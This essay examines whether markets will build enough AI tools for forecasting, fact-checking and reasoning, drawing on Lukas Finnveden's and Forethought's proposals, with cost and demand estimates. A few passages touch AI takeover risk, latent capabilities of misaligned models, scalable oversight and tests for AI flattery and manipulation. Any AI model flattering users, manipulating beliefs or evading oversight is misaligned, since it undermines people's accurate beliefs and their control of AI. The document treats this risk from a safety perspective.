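# Lukas Finnveden and Forethought on whether markets will build enough AI tools for finding out what is true

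## What the two works propose and why they want the tools early

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and reasoning aids. Researchers on AI risk use the word "epistemics" for how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Companies already sell some of these tools, and ordinary chatbots do part of the same work. Since early 2024, a few researchers have argued that the other tools may come too late, and that funders and people who work on AI risk should work to get them built sooner. How good that advice is depends on how much it matters to have a tool early, and on how much of the work companies would have done anyway for paying customers.

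### The texts and their authors

Lukas Finnveden released *Project ideas: Epistemics*, a list of useful projects that someone could start, on 3 January 2024. It is the third of five posts in his series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*. He wrote the series for a world where transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate almost all economically relevant human work, arrives within about ten years. Finnveden credits many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI. Finnveden's forum profile described him as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and noted that all opinions were his own. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists him as an affiliate and hosts a copy of the list. He has since become an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety group,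 according to Forethought's podcast page.

Finnveden returned to the subject on 23 August 2024 with *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, a longer piece on which projects would still matter a few years later. The other main work, *AI Tools for Existential Security* by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, appeared on 14 March 2025. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt ask which AI applications would help humanity get through existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought. Cotton-Barratt is a research consultant who, like Finnveden, once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator for projects on technology risk, supported his work on the paper.

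Agreement between the two works is weak evidence that either is right, because the writers know each other's thinking well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt cite Finnveden's August follow-up in their section on epistemics and thank him for comments. He had earlier thanked Cotton-Barratt for comments on the series.

They also differ in how much they say about markets. Finnveden says very little about them in the January list. He suggests in passing that public tests of language models could slightly improve AI companies' incentives, and in a footnote he advises people to work on neglected abilities such as forecasting and avoid "commercially incentivized" ones such as coding. He argues mainly from urgency and path dependence, the tendency of early events to constrain later ones. In his follow-up, he reasons explicitly about what companies will and won't build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do the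 same in the 2025 paper, claiming that markets supply most valuable applications fairly soon but leave gaps.

### The tools they want

Forecasting comes first in both works. Finnveden especially wants conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under each choice open to a decision-maker. He says AI suits the task because researchers can ask a model about events after its training data ends and score its answers against what happened, an independent check known in the field as ground truth. They can then change the method, rerun the same questions and keep whatever scores better. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they remember what happened.

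Training AI forecasters on past events is difficult because they need to read old news articles, which publishers sometimes update with information about what happened later. Finnveden recounts in the follow-up that one research team allowed its system to use only a handful of websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. He would like someone to try training models on text in chronological order, so that each new batch gives them practice at prediction. A developer would have to commit to this before starting a large training run, so small trials would have to come well before then. There is little ground truth to train on for questions more than a year out, so he proposes using forecasts over one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument tend to hold up, then applying those lessons to longer-range forecasts.

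Both works also propose tools for fact-checking. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want systems that check claims to a high standard, or that rate other systems for truthfulness, so that people know what they can rely on. Finnveden imagines an assistant that checks everything its user reads and supplies relevant statistics unasked. He also suggests a defence against manipulation, which he takes from Tom Davidson, another researcher in this circle. The idea is to find out which arguments persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and train an AI to flag them.

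Philosophy differs from the other areas because much of it has no ground truth. Its questions are still practical. Finnveden asks which digital minds deserve moral consideration, and when a person should settle a view rather than keep deliberating. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about moral errors that are subtle and catastrophic. In January 2024, Finnveden hoped that methods that work on checkable questions would also work on uncheckable ones, but nobody has yet shown that they do. By April 2026, he and Cotton-Barratt sounded more worried. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, they warn that people are poor judges of whether a conceptual clarification is right or merely satisfying, so training that rewards what people like could easily produce persuasiveness.

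Finnveden also lists several smaller reasoning aids. One would take in a lot of information about a user's views and look for contradictions, or for cases where the user holds two arguments to different standards of evidence. Another would predict how people with a different ideology would answer an argument, accurately enough that those people would accept the answer as their own. Others would turn vague claims into measurable ones, or notice when a familiar bias may be affecting the user's thinking and suggest a way to correct for it. Finnveden reports a worry from the researcher Fin Moorhouse that the tool for finding contradictions could lead some people deeper into conspiracy theories, because someone who firmly believes one may need to believe several more to make their views consistent.

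Many of Finnveden's proposals are for organisations or laws, not software that anyone would sell. He suggests a research group that would use AI to review evidence on many topics in the open style of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and a non-partisan government agency for AI policy advice, modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office. The abstract of Forethought's copy of the list names two favourite projects: an organisation that starts using AI to investigate important questions, and legislation against bad persuasion. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues drew up more detailed designs for particular tools in 2025 and 2026.

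### Why early arrival might matter

Finnveden notes that hardly anyone wants AI to seize power. He thinks that if it does, the most likely reason is that people in charge underestimated the danger, so excellent and trusted advice about it would prevent much of that danger. In the follow-up, he says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

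That is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people who see a danger clearly will act on it. But a company can believe that its next model is risky and build it anyway because a rival will. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a separate problem and propose separate tools for it, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification.

Finnveden says one of the best arguments against working on the hard questions today is that AI will get better at advice anyway, so people can wait until it does. He answers that nobody knows whether good advice will come before or after the capabilities that make it necessary. There is some reason to expect it to come after, because current AI methods learn best where feedback is plentiful. Somebody building a frightening technology finds out quickly whether it works, while somebody writing policy on how to handle it may wait years to find out whether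 the policy works, or never know.

The follow-up develops this into a contrast between "understanding" (forecasting, strategy, policy, philosophy) and "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology, robotics). Building has better feedback, is easier to model precisely with mathematics, divides more easily into specialised parts, and is less distorted by political bias. Finnveden grants exceptions to all of these points. He suspects, but is not confident, that more understanding relative to building would be good.

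Recent measurements fit Finnveden's 2024 guess about where the gap in AI abilities would lie. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Meanwhile, the models kept improving at work that can be checked automatically. METR chose these few judgment tasks for their bearing on AI research, and none of them was policy advice.

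If advice lags by default, somebody could try to change the order in which technologies arrive. This is called differential development, and it means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Slowing down the dangerous ones is another way to do this, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) why they prefer acceleration. A team can build a forecaster on its own, but delaying a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone's agreement, since one developer who refuses can still build it. Trying to delay it also makes opponents of people who want the technology for good reasons.

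### Reputation and the veil of ignorance

Finnveden also gives reasons for starting early that would hold even if good advice were sure to arrive on time. Trust takes years to build, so an institution that people will trust during a crisis needs a track record from before it. The first institution in its niche may also keep a lasting advantage.

The same advantage could go to a bad tool. In their 2026 article, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this danger trust lock-in, where a tool that won trust early stays dominant even if it doesn't deserve it. A mediocre fact-checker with many users can recommend itself and criticize its rivals. They reply that some tool will be first regardless, and that it would be a pity if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who stayed out. This is a fair answer for a builder with good judgment and honest motives, but it gives a funder no way to identify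 such builders. For that, they look to open systems that outsiders can audit.

Finnveden also appeals to a veil of ignorance. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side a careful AI method will favor. Until they know, opponents may agree that a method is sound and promise to give its results some weight. Once the results are known, the losing side has a strong reason to find fault with the method. So Finnveden wants good tools in use before then, while people can still go on record as trusting them. His proposal for a non-partisan government agency relies heavily on this argument. The argument is weak because these endorsements aren't binding, and people often abandon experts who reach inconvenient conclusions. An earlier endorsement makes it more embarrassing to reject the method later, which helps, but Finnveden offers no evidence on how much.

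Both arguments stem from a fear that bad epistemics may not correct themselves, because people with poor judgment will also judge badly which methods to switch to. Some might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find repugnant, and so never hear the case for a view that is correct. In the follow-up, Finnveden says his arguments for path dependence are less solid than his arguments that epistemics matter at all, which seems right.

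### What a few months can change

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's main argument is that when AI is moving fast, a small shift in timing can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it protects against. They concede that nobody is likely to move an important application forward by decades. A project can hope for counterfactual acceleration, meaning that a tool arrives earlier than it would have without the project. They expect a gain of a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for some others.

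Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability arrives in month 12 and the tool that would warn of it arrives in month 14. A project that speeds up the tool by three months would bring it to month 11, before the capability, but a one-month speedup would only bring it to month 13, still after the capability.

A three-month speed-up reverses the order only if the tool would otherwise have come less than three months after the danger. If the tool is equally likely to come at any point from a year before the danger to a year after it, the speed-up makes the difference in one case out of eight. That chance may be well worth pursuing if the danger is extinction, but it is much weaker than the claim that "small speed-ups flip the order". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also note that people need time to build other systems on top of a new capability. If the government in the first example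 needs two months to start using the tool, month 11 is too late, and the project would have to gain more than four months.

They also argue that a tool a few months behind the best available models may be a good deal less capable. METR's researchers measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 (2^(3/3.6)) in three months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a tool running on a model three months behind the trend would have a horizon of about 15 hours.

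The growth rate looks fairly solid. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, which would put the factor between about 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons are much less certain. The tasks are also largely software tasks, and METR's staff caution in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they are cleaner than real economic work and that models do worse on messier tasks. A factor of 1.8 in the length of a coding task does not translate into forecasts or policy advice that are 1.8 times as good, and METR's own evidence about judgment suggests that the loss in those areas could be smaller.

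A tool's lead of a few months will usually disappear as general models improve. In the appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say the lead can still be worth pursuing if it comes at a critical moment, or if the early version attracts data and investment that keep the tool ahead for a while. The first condition is hard to plan for because it requires some idea of when the critical moment will be.

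### Whether the work would speed up AI in general

Many people who worry about existential risk would like AI to progress more slowly, so they are suspicious of a programme to build more AI applications. Better tools could attract investment or produce techniques that speed up AI research. In the illustration above, the tool arrived only one month before the danger. If the project that sped up the tool also brought the danger forward by six weeks, the danger would still come first, and it would come sooner than it would have without the project.

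Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer by separating applications that are peripheral to AI progress from those that would speed it up. A peripheral tool, such as automated negotiation, might speed AI up by adding to the general excitement and slow it down by drawing talented people away from core research. They expect the net effect to be very small. For applications with real spillovers, such as automated research, they recommend weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against the improvements the world would have made with the extra time. They count any shortening of timelines as a downside. This is the right comparison, but they put no numbers into it and don't say which epistemic tools are peripheral. A forecaster seems close to peripheral, but a general assistant for hard reasoning probably isn't.

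Finnveden instead distinguishes between adding to a model's capabilities and eliciting those it already has. He thinks the danger from a misaligned model comes mostly from its latent capabilities, the ones it has whether or not its developers know how to use them. He prefers projects that elicit these capabilities, because they leave that danger unchanged, show developers what the model can do, and let them use the same abilities to supervise AI. He concedes in a footnote that better elicitation could speed up AI research and so produce more capable models. He accepts this risk because the effect is indirect, and because he thinks developers can probably reach dangerous models by scaling up and tinkering with existing ones, even without better reasoning tools.

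The distinction is hard to apply in practice. Training a model to forecast does some of both, as Finnveden acknowledges in the follow-up. He expects the net effect to be somewhat fewer abilities that people can't elicit, but he isn't fully confident. His remark about scaling and tinkering is also dated. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 study in which METR estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. If AI already contributes that much to AI research, a tool that makes models better at choosing research directions would speed up progress considerably. The objection is weaker for a fact-checker or a tool that finds contradictions in someone's political views, and Finnveden's advice to favour neglected abilities over commercially attractive ones points towards tools like those.

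### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be focusing on AI applications, and that the share could easily pass one half by the time these applications become very important.

The 30% figure covers all three of their categories: epistemic tools; coordination tools, such as the negotiation and treaty-verification systems; and tools aimed at specific risks, such as automated AI safety research, better information security and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. They do not say how to divide the 30% among the three. Automated safety research alone could occupy a great many people, so the recommendation could be met with fairly little work on forecasting and fact-checking.

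Their reasons are that AI will do a growing share of all important work, so directing it has more effect than doing technical work by hand, and that few people have explored the area. They add that many teams can work on applications in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for a few ways to have influence. The 30% is their judgment, and they give no calculation for it. How much the next person to join would achieve depends on which of these tools companies will build anyway.

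## Why markets are expected to leave gaps

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most valuable AI applications soon after models become good enough to support them. They still see work for funders, because "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". They expect this work to speed up a tool by only weeks or months if it is obviously profitable or in fashion, but by many months or even years if it would earn little, is hard to envision, or is held up by something other than AI.

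### Slow markets

The argument that markets need time rests on the growth of the AI industry. Money and people keep moving into it, which suggests to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt that good opportunities outnumber the teams pursuing them. If so, extra money and labour should make almost any application arrive sooner. Vaintrob told Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast that she thinks models can often do a task at least months before anyone can use a product that does it, because so few people are turning models into products. She recalled that 80% or 90% of the companies in the latest intake at Y Combinator, a startup incubator, were working on AI.

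That figure points to a rush of founders, which suggests both that there were opportunities to fill and that founders are now filling them. The argument also applies equally to every AI application, from expense reports to forecasting, so it gives no reason to think that epistemic tools are especially late. And if skilled people are scarce, a funder who hires five engineers to build a fact-checker is taking them away from other work that may also have been useful.

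### Tools that pay too little

One argument is that some AI tools for finding out what is true are public goods. Their benefits reach people who do not pay for them, so private buyers spend too little on them. Suppose a health ministry buys a forecasting tool that warns it early about an epidemic. Neighbouring countries benefit from the faster response, but the seller can charge only the ministry. Vaintrob adds that some of the most important users, such as officials and policymakers, won't spend much on technology.

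Other tools are hard for customers to imagine. They already know what a coding assistant is, but hardly anyone has a budget for software that searches a minister's stated views for contradictions. In other cases the AI is good enough, but a policymaker may be unable to use the product because it lacks the right privacy or security features. For such cases, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest paying for privacy systems, better interfaces or a brand that people trust.

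Moorhouse challenged the public-goods argument for cybersecurity. Vaintrob had suggested that companies and governments invest too little in it because they don't count the full benefit of lowering existential risk. Moorhouse was very sceptical that this was true of AI companies, which he expected to spend billions on protecting themselves. He also pointed out that people who care about existential risk have little influence in such a large industry. Vaintrob, who like Moorhouse had no figures, said she didn't know the situation inside AI companies, but maintained that governments were clearly underinvesting and that biotechnology companies probably were too.

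Companies may still build a tool when most of its benefit goes to the public. Suppose a tool would be worth $100 million to the world, and a company could charge $5 million in total for it (the numbers are invented). The company would make a profit if the tool cost $2 million to build, but not if it cost $8 million. So the gap depends on the cost of building as well as on who benefits, and AI keeps making software cheaper to build. Once the cost of the $8 million tool falls to $4 million, it becomes profitable too. It may still be delayed, because a company with few engineers will put them on its most profitable projects first.

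### How a funder's effect can shrink

In Forethought's appendices to the 2025 paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider several reasons why a funder might achieve less than it hopes, including that companies take the best opportunities first and leave little to speed up. They reply that a funder can choose applications that the market rewards poorly. This is reasonable, since a tool can be very important without being profitable. But a tool may also be unprofitable because nobody wants it, and a funder has to tell these cases apart.

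Subsidised work can also displace commercial work. If a funder pays for a tool that companies would have built, those companies may turn to other products, and when the grant ends the tool returns to the level it would have reached without the grant. Moorhouse put a version of this to Vaintrob in the podcast, suggesting that an investor who cares about impact may simply replace one who doesn't, and that the second investor's money then goes to an unrelated application.

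Suppose a funder expects a forecasting tool to arrive in month 12. It pays a team that ships the tool in month 6, so it counts a gain of six months. But a company was already building a similar tool and would have shipped it in month 8, so the true gain is two months. If the grant was $3 million, each month gained cost $1.5 million, three times what the funder thought. The result would be worse if the company then cancelled a better product because the free tool had taken its customers. The funder can also underestimate the gain. If no company would have shipped the tool before month 20, the grant gained at least fourteen months.

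Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market may respond slowly, perhaps over a year or two, and that the tool would be available in the meantime. They give no evidence for the "year or two". Their reply also wouldn't apply to the example above, because the company had started before the grant.

The third worry is that AI may soon do in a few days what takes a team a year today, so the funder will have paid a high price for something others can copy cheaply. The appendices recommend work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or experiments on living things. Forethought's 2026 article gives examples closer to epistemic tools, such as collecting people's judgments about what a wise decision looks like or recording researchers' internal discussions as training data. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also expect that automated development could need a lot of computing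 power. A strong tool might then be quick but expensive to build, and it would get built only if somebody with enough computing power cared about it.

Better models can also make a tool pointless before anyone copies it, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. For this reason the appendices favour aiming at near-term gains, and favour datasets over scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks a task into steps and gives the model tools to use. Vaintrob is willing to defend scaffolding too, since even a short lead can matter at a critical moment. She recalled a paper from about late 2023 by Epoch, a research group. As she remembered it, improvements made after a model's main training could help as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in that training. The figure describes the models of 2023.

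The last reply is that a funder can work with the market by demonstrating that an application is valuable, so that companies take it up. This suits tools that companies haven't thought of. It helps much less with tools that would lose money, because a demonstration doesn't make anybody pay for them. For those, Vaintrob mentions an advance market commitment, which is a promise to pay a developer who meets a target, such as getting many people to use a fact-checker. That target would reward popularity, so a funder would want to add a test of accuracy.

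### Finnveden's two tests

Finnveden had similar worries in August 2024. He thought it would be fairly easy to improve AI's epistemic abilities for a while, but that much of this work would stop mattering after a couple of years. In his view, lasting work has to address a problem that more computing power won't solve by default and that industry has little incentive to solve. The first condition comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise.

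A forecasting program that makes a model estimate a base rate, then list arguments, then average several answers would probably fail the first test. Finnveden expects later systems to decide for themselves when to do each step. But Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, writes in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* that he expects good systems to need a lot of scaffolding. One of his main uncertainties is how much scaffolding matters compared with better models.

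The second test rules out some of the most useful work. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to gain a lot from synthetic data (training data that models produce) and from agents that can work for longer and use software made for humans. He would leave both to industry, which has huge incentives to pursue them.

He wants people to automate the writing and resolving of forecasting questions. One model would write questions about tomorrow's news, another would forecast the answers, and another would read the next day's newspaper and score them. With more computing power, the same system could produce more questions to train on. His main concern in 2024 was that models might not yet be quite good enough.

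He also wants better ways to date old web pages for tests on past events. Researchers could look for a page in old copies of the web, read its metadata, or have a model guess its date. The dates needn't be perfect, because mistaking an old page for a new one only loses a little data, though the opposite mistake can give away the answer.

Finnveden lists benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, because they can motivate other people's work for a long time and show decision-makers how good the models are. They also fit the economic argument, because a public benchmark helps both a company that sells an AI forecaster and its rivals, so each has a reason to let someone else pay for it.

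The last project he favours is running experiments on which arguments, and which ways of talking with an AI, lead people towards the truth. It passes the first test more clearly than anything else on the list. Researchers can't easily rerun the past with human subjects, and if a question takes a year to resolve, more computing power won't make it resolve sooner. The project probably passes the second test too, because companies have good reason to study which answers their users like, but less reason to find out whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

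Scalable oversight is a less clear example of a gap. It means supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor, usually by giving the supervisor AI help. Finnveden wants to use it to elicit what a model knows. For example, a model trained to predict the stock market might form interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. He notes that Anthropic and DeepMind already have teams working on the problem, and that OpenAI has done closely related work. He still says that all the projects on his list do well by his criteria.

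Scalable oversight as a whole doesn't clearly pass the second test. AI companies have a commercial reason to work on it, because customers will hesitate to give hard tasks to a model whose work nobody can check. But part of it may pass. Finnveden contrasts asking whether some code has a backdoor with asking what would happen if the United States made a particular deal with China over transformative AI. Companies sell a lot of code, so they have an obvious reason to get questions like the one about backdoors right. Questions like the one about China are politically charged and their answers are slow to check, so a funder is more likely to add something there.

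The two tests also conflict, because AI companies tend to look for methods that improve with more computing power. Automatic question-writing produces training data by machine, so it stays neglected only while companies don't care much about forecasting. An economist looking for a paying customer would usually think of finance first, and Benjamin Todd (2024), in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, suggested it as a place to start selling such tools. By 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden thought that appetite for investment in forecasting "probably already exists". They now say that the most useful near-term investment might be in data infrastructure, such as models trained with strict historical cutoffs. This is close to Finnveden's earlier idea of dating old pages.

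### Whether people will want the tools

Forecasting never caught on widely among humans, even though its basic practices, such as putting probabilities on important questions and keeping score, take little effort. Finnveden is sceptical that this means demand for AI forecasting will be low too, though he says he doesn't know much about why human forecasting failed to spread. He guesses that the practices help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions are slow to change their habits. He thinks AI forecasting will catch on more easily because AI developers already measure performance numerically, and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that people will have strong incentives to switch.

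The point about measurement applies to developers, but the reluctance may come from buyers. A minister may not want a public record of the probability that a policy will fail, whoever produced it. Vaintrob also worries about adoption. She thinks AI could grade pundits' past statements, but wonders how to get people to look at the grades. She would rather improve the platforms people already use.

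If Finnveden is right that the incentives are strong, the case for funding is weaker, because companies will want to sell a product that beats human experts and that customers are eager to buy. If he is wrong, a funder can build a tool that nobody uses. The best opportunities for funders are between these cases, where people would value a tool once they had it but companies are slow to see this, or where the people who need it can't pay.

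AI companies could close much of the gap themselves, since they have the best models and the most computing power. Finnveden can easily imagine them working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, or using their models almost entirely for other things, such as technical research. He admits that his uncertainty may only reflect his own ignorance. If the companies do neglect this work, he expects the neglect to be temporary, because sufficiently capable models will be easy to apply to such questions. But he worries about a delay around the time transformative AI arrives, so he would like people to start forecasting projects inside these companies, or at least to impress the companies with what such tools can do.

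In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools by default. The reader argued that politicians would love to know which policies will be popular, academics would love to know which papers will replicate, and businesses could use negotiation tools in mergers. This reader would have put about 5% of the existential risk field on AI applications, compared with the paper's 30%, and would have concentrated on automating AI safety research, where the commercial incentive seemed weaker.

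One of the paper's authors replied that these tools will find markets eventually, but that even a short acceleration may matter and that they won't obviously be among the most profitable things to build. The author added that the same argument would apply to safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the delay will be. The reader's examples are also less reassuring than they look, because academics may want to know which papers will replicate but have no money to find out, and a tool that predicts for politicians what will be popular may not identify what is dangerous.

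Another reader, commenting on Forethought's 2026 article, hoped that as more businesses adopt AI, developers will have more reason to make it correct and less reason to make it flattering. This is plausible where the customer loses money on a wrong answer, but less so for political news, where someone can hold a false belief for years without being harmed by it. The same reader shared the worry that better epistemics would also speed up AI research. If so, AI companies will pursue general accuracy for their own reasons, and a funder would do better to concentrate on narrower uses.

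### Tools that nobody has built

Forethought's 2026 article comes closest to describing an observed gap. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say that two years earlier the main obstacle was the quality of the models. Now they are fairly confident that people could build a number of very useful tools with existing models but haven't. They don't list those tools in the article. A reader who agreed with them offered Google's Co-Scientist, a system for generating and testing scientific hypotheses, as an example of what current models can do. But one of the world's largest companies built Co-Scientist, so it is better evidence that the market supplies such tools than that it leaves a gap.

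A product can also be missing for more than one reason. In the podcast, Moorhouse gave the example of two people who want to bet on an event but can't agree on exact terms. They could have a model read the news and decide who won, which he thought was already possible with the models of the time. Perhaps such obvious uses go unbuilt because there are more ideas than people to build them, or because users are hard to win over. Funding developers addresses the first problem but does little about the second.

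Measuring the delay for any one tool would require knowing when models became good enough for it, when a company released it, and whether more money would have brought it sooner. Neither Finnveden nor Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt attempt this in the works that set out the argument. They give plausible conditions under which companies will build too little, but whether a particular tool meets those conditions depends on what it costs and who would pay for it.

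## Estimates of cost and demand, tool by tool

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oly Sourbut published "design sketches" of thirteen AI tools they would like somebody to build. Rose Hadshar joined them for the 2026 pieces. They suggest possible first customers for most of the tools and estimate the running cost of three in dollars. In the series overview, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), they call these early sketches and expect some of the tools worth building to look quite different.

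The sketches contain more detail on cost than on demand. The cost figures are rough calculations by people who want the tools to exist, and the lists of customers are informed guesses. The researchers report no buyer surveys or price trials, and they recommend that whoever takes up the work do market research.

### What three of the tools would cost to run

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, often five times as much.

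Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending X's context notes to the whole internet, with AI writing the notes and predicting which ones readers will find helpful. On X, readers can write a note on a misleading post, and X shows the note to everyone if enough people across the political spectrum find it helpful. The researchers assume that a model writes about 1,000 tokens per post, including working out whether the post needs a note. They think 100 tokens is probably too low and 10,000 too high. They estimate that this would cost roughly $0.01 to $0.10 per post on the good models of the time.

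That range still holds. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $40 per million tokens written, so 1,000 tokens cost 4 cents. A web search adds 1 cent and reading an average web page adds about 2 cents, for a total of about 7 cents. That is trivial for a post with thousands of readers, but it would be a waste on a post that three people see.

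Flagging misleading rhetoric takes far more computing, because the model has to examine every sentence. This tool would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim. Forethought's researchers suppose that a person reads a 20-sentence page in two minutes, and that the tool calls a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens each time:

- 30 pages an hour × 20 sentences = 600 sentences
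- 600 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3 million tokens

They put the cost at $1 or more for an hour of reading, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. They also say five calls of this size are probably excessive.

At Anthropic's current prices, the cost depends almost entirely on the model. The cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so the 3 million tokens used in an hour cost between $0.30 (if the model only reads) and $1.50 (if it only writes). Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million, so the same number of tokens costs between $24 and $120. If each call consists of 800 tokens of reading and 200 of writing, an hour costs $0.54 on Haiku and $43.20 on Fable. Somebody who reads for an hour a day would pay about $16 a month with Haiku and about $1,300 with Fable. The researchers thought an always-on version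 would be too expensive for most people. That is no longer true if a small model can do the job well, but a small model may fail at tasks like spotting a misused citation.

Readers can also share the cost. Marking up a five-page article takes 500,000 tokens, which cost $7.20 on Fable with the same mix of reading and writing. If the article has 10,000 readers, that is less than a tenth of a cent each. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, so a publisher that marked up its articles overnight would pay $3.60 per article.

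The third estimate is for a reliability tracker, which would collect a public figure's past statements, check the factual claims against primary sources, and see whether predictions came true and promises were kept. Evaluating one claim might take thousands of tokens, and a meaningful record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, so Forethought's estimate for one person ranges from cents to hundreds of dollars. A record of 1,000 claims at 3,000 tokens each would use 3 million tokens, the same as an hour of rhetoric flags, and cost $0.30 to $1.50 on Haiku or $24 to $120 on Fable. The low figure leaves out searches. Looking up each claim once would add $10, more than six times the cost of the Haiku tokens.

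The researchers note that costs could fall if prices keep dropping. Prices can also rise. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a promotional price of $10 per million tokens written for the Gemini 4 Argon model through 30 November 2026, rising to $20 on 1 December.

Even so, computing costs probably don't explain why a free, trusted tracker of politicians' statements is hard to find. Someone has to build the tracker, persuade people to trust it, and deal with people who get low ratings. Forethought lists "How do you avoid being sued?" among the main challenges, and one lawsuit could cost more than the tokens for a thousand track records. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings and perhaps create rival tools.

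### Who would pay

Most of the customers Forethought's researchers suggest are people for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. Peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists might want a tool that flags rhetoric, and writers might want it to warn them before they publish. Finance companies might buy track records of the firms whose statements they trade on. Managers might want to know which colleagues' predictions are worth listening to.

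The same sketch describes two tools without estimating their cost. Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and see the chain of sources behind it, with a reliability score for each. Developers of AI systems for fields where errors have serious consequences might want the underlying database. But the tool would be most useful at a large scale, so a builder would learn little from a small version, and the researchers suggest starting with components that are useful on their own. The other tool is a public set of tests for bias, flattery and manipulation in AI systems. One test would swap the company or ideology in an otherwise identical scenario and check whether the model's answer changes. The researchers expect journalists and opinion leaders to use the results, but not most people.

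The tools generally help most when they reach many people, but most people won't care enough to look for them. For example, someone who enjoys a misleading article has no particular reason to install software that points out its faults.

Even people who want the information may not pay for it. Suppose a senator's track record costs $100 to produce and is worth 5 cents to each of 10,000 readers (the numbers are invented). Its total value is $500, but no single reader would pay $100 for it. Charging each reader a penny would cover the cost, but handling so small a payment costs more than a penny, and anyone who has seen the rating can repeat it for free. A seller might instead cover the cost with advertising, or by selling a subscription to thousands of track records. The example gives a reason to expect too few public track records, but it doesn't prove that nobody could sell them.

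By contrast, a trading firm that expects to make $5,000 from learning that a chief executive usually misses deadlines will happily pay $100 for the executive's record. It will also keep the result private, because the information loses its trading value once rivals have it. Ten firms might each pay $100 for the same work while the public sees none of it. Companies could therefore build excellent reliability trackers and leave voters no better informed, so a funder could still help by paying for an open version.

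Forethought's researchers expect most of the benefit to come from changes in how public figures behave. A politician who knows that a false statement will show up in a rating has less reason to lie. This also benefits people who never look at the ratings, whom a seller can't charge. But the ratings will deter lying only once enough voters or journalists see them.

Their main suggestions are to build the tools into platforms and browsers that people already use, or to give them to experts who pass the benefit on. They compare the second route to weather satellites, which improve everyone's forecasts even though hardly anyone looks at the data directly. Somebody still has to pay the experts. A reader who commented on one of the sketches asked Forethought what would reward the power users whose checking everybody else relies on.

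### Tools for personal decisions

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that would help people make choices they won't regret. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note, and it gives no dollar figures for the tools.

Two of the five have fairly obvious business customers. A briefing tool would do the work of a chief of staff, gathering the background to a decision and setting out the options. A "guardian angel" would watch for mistakes and warn its users before they send an angry email or make a reckless trade. The researchers think finance, law and healthcare organisations might be the first to adopt these tools. The guardian angel could be expensive to run, and it would have to be very reliable for users to put up with its interruptions.

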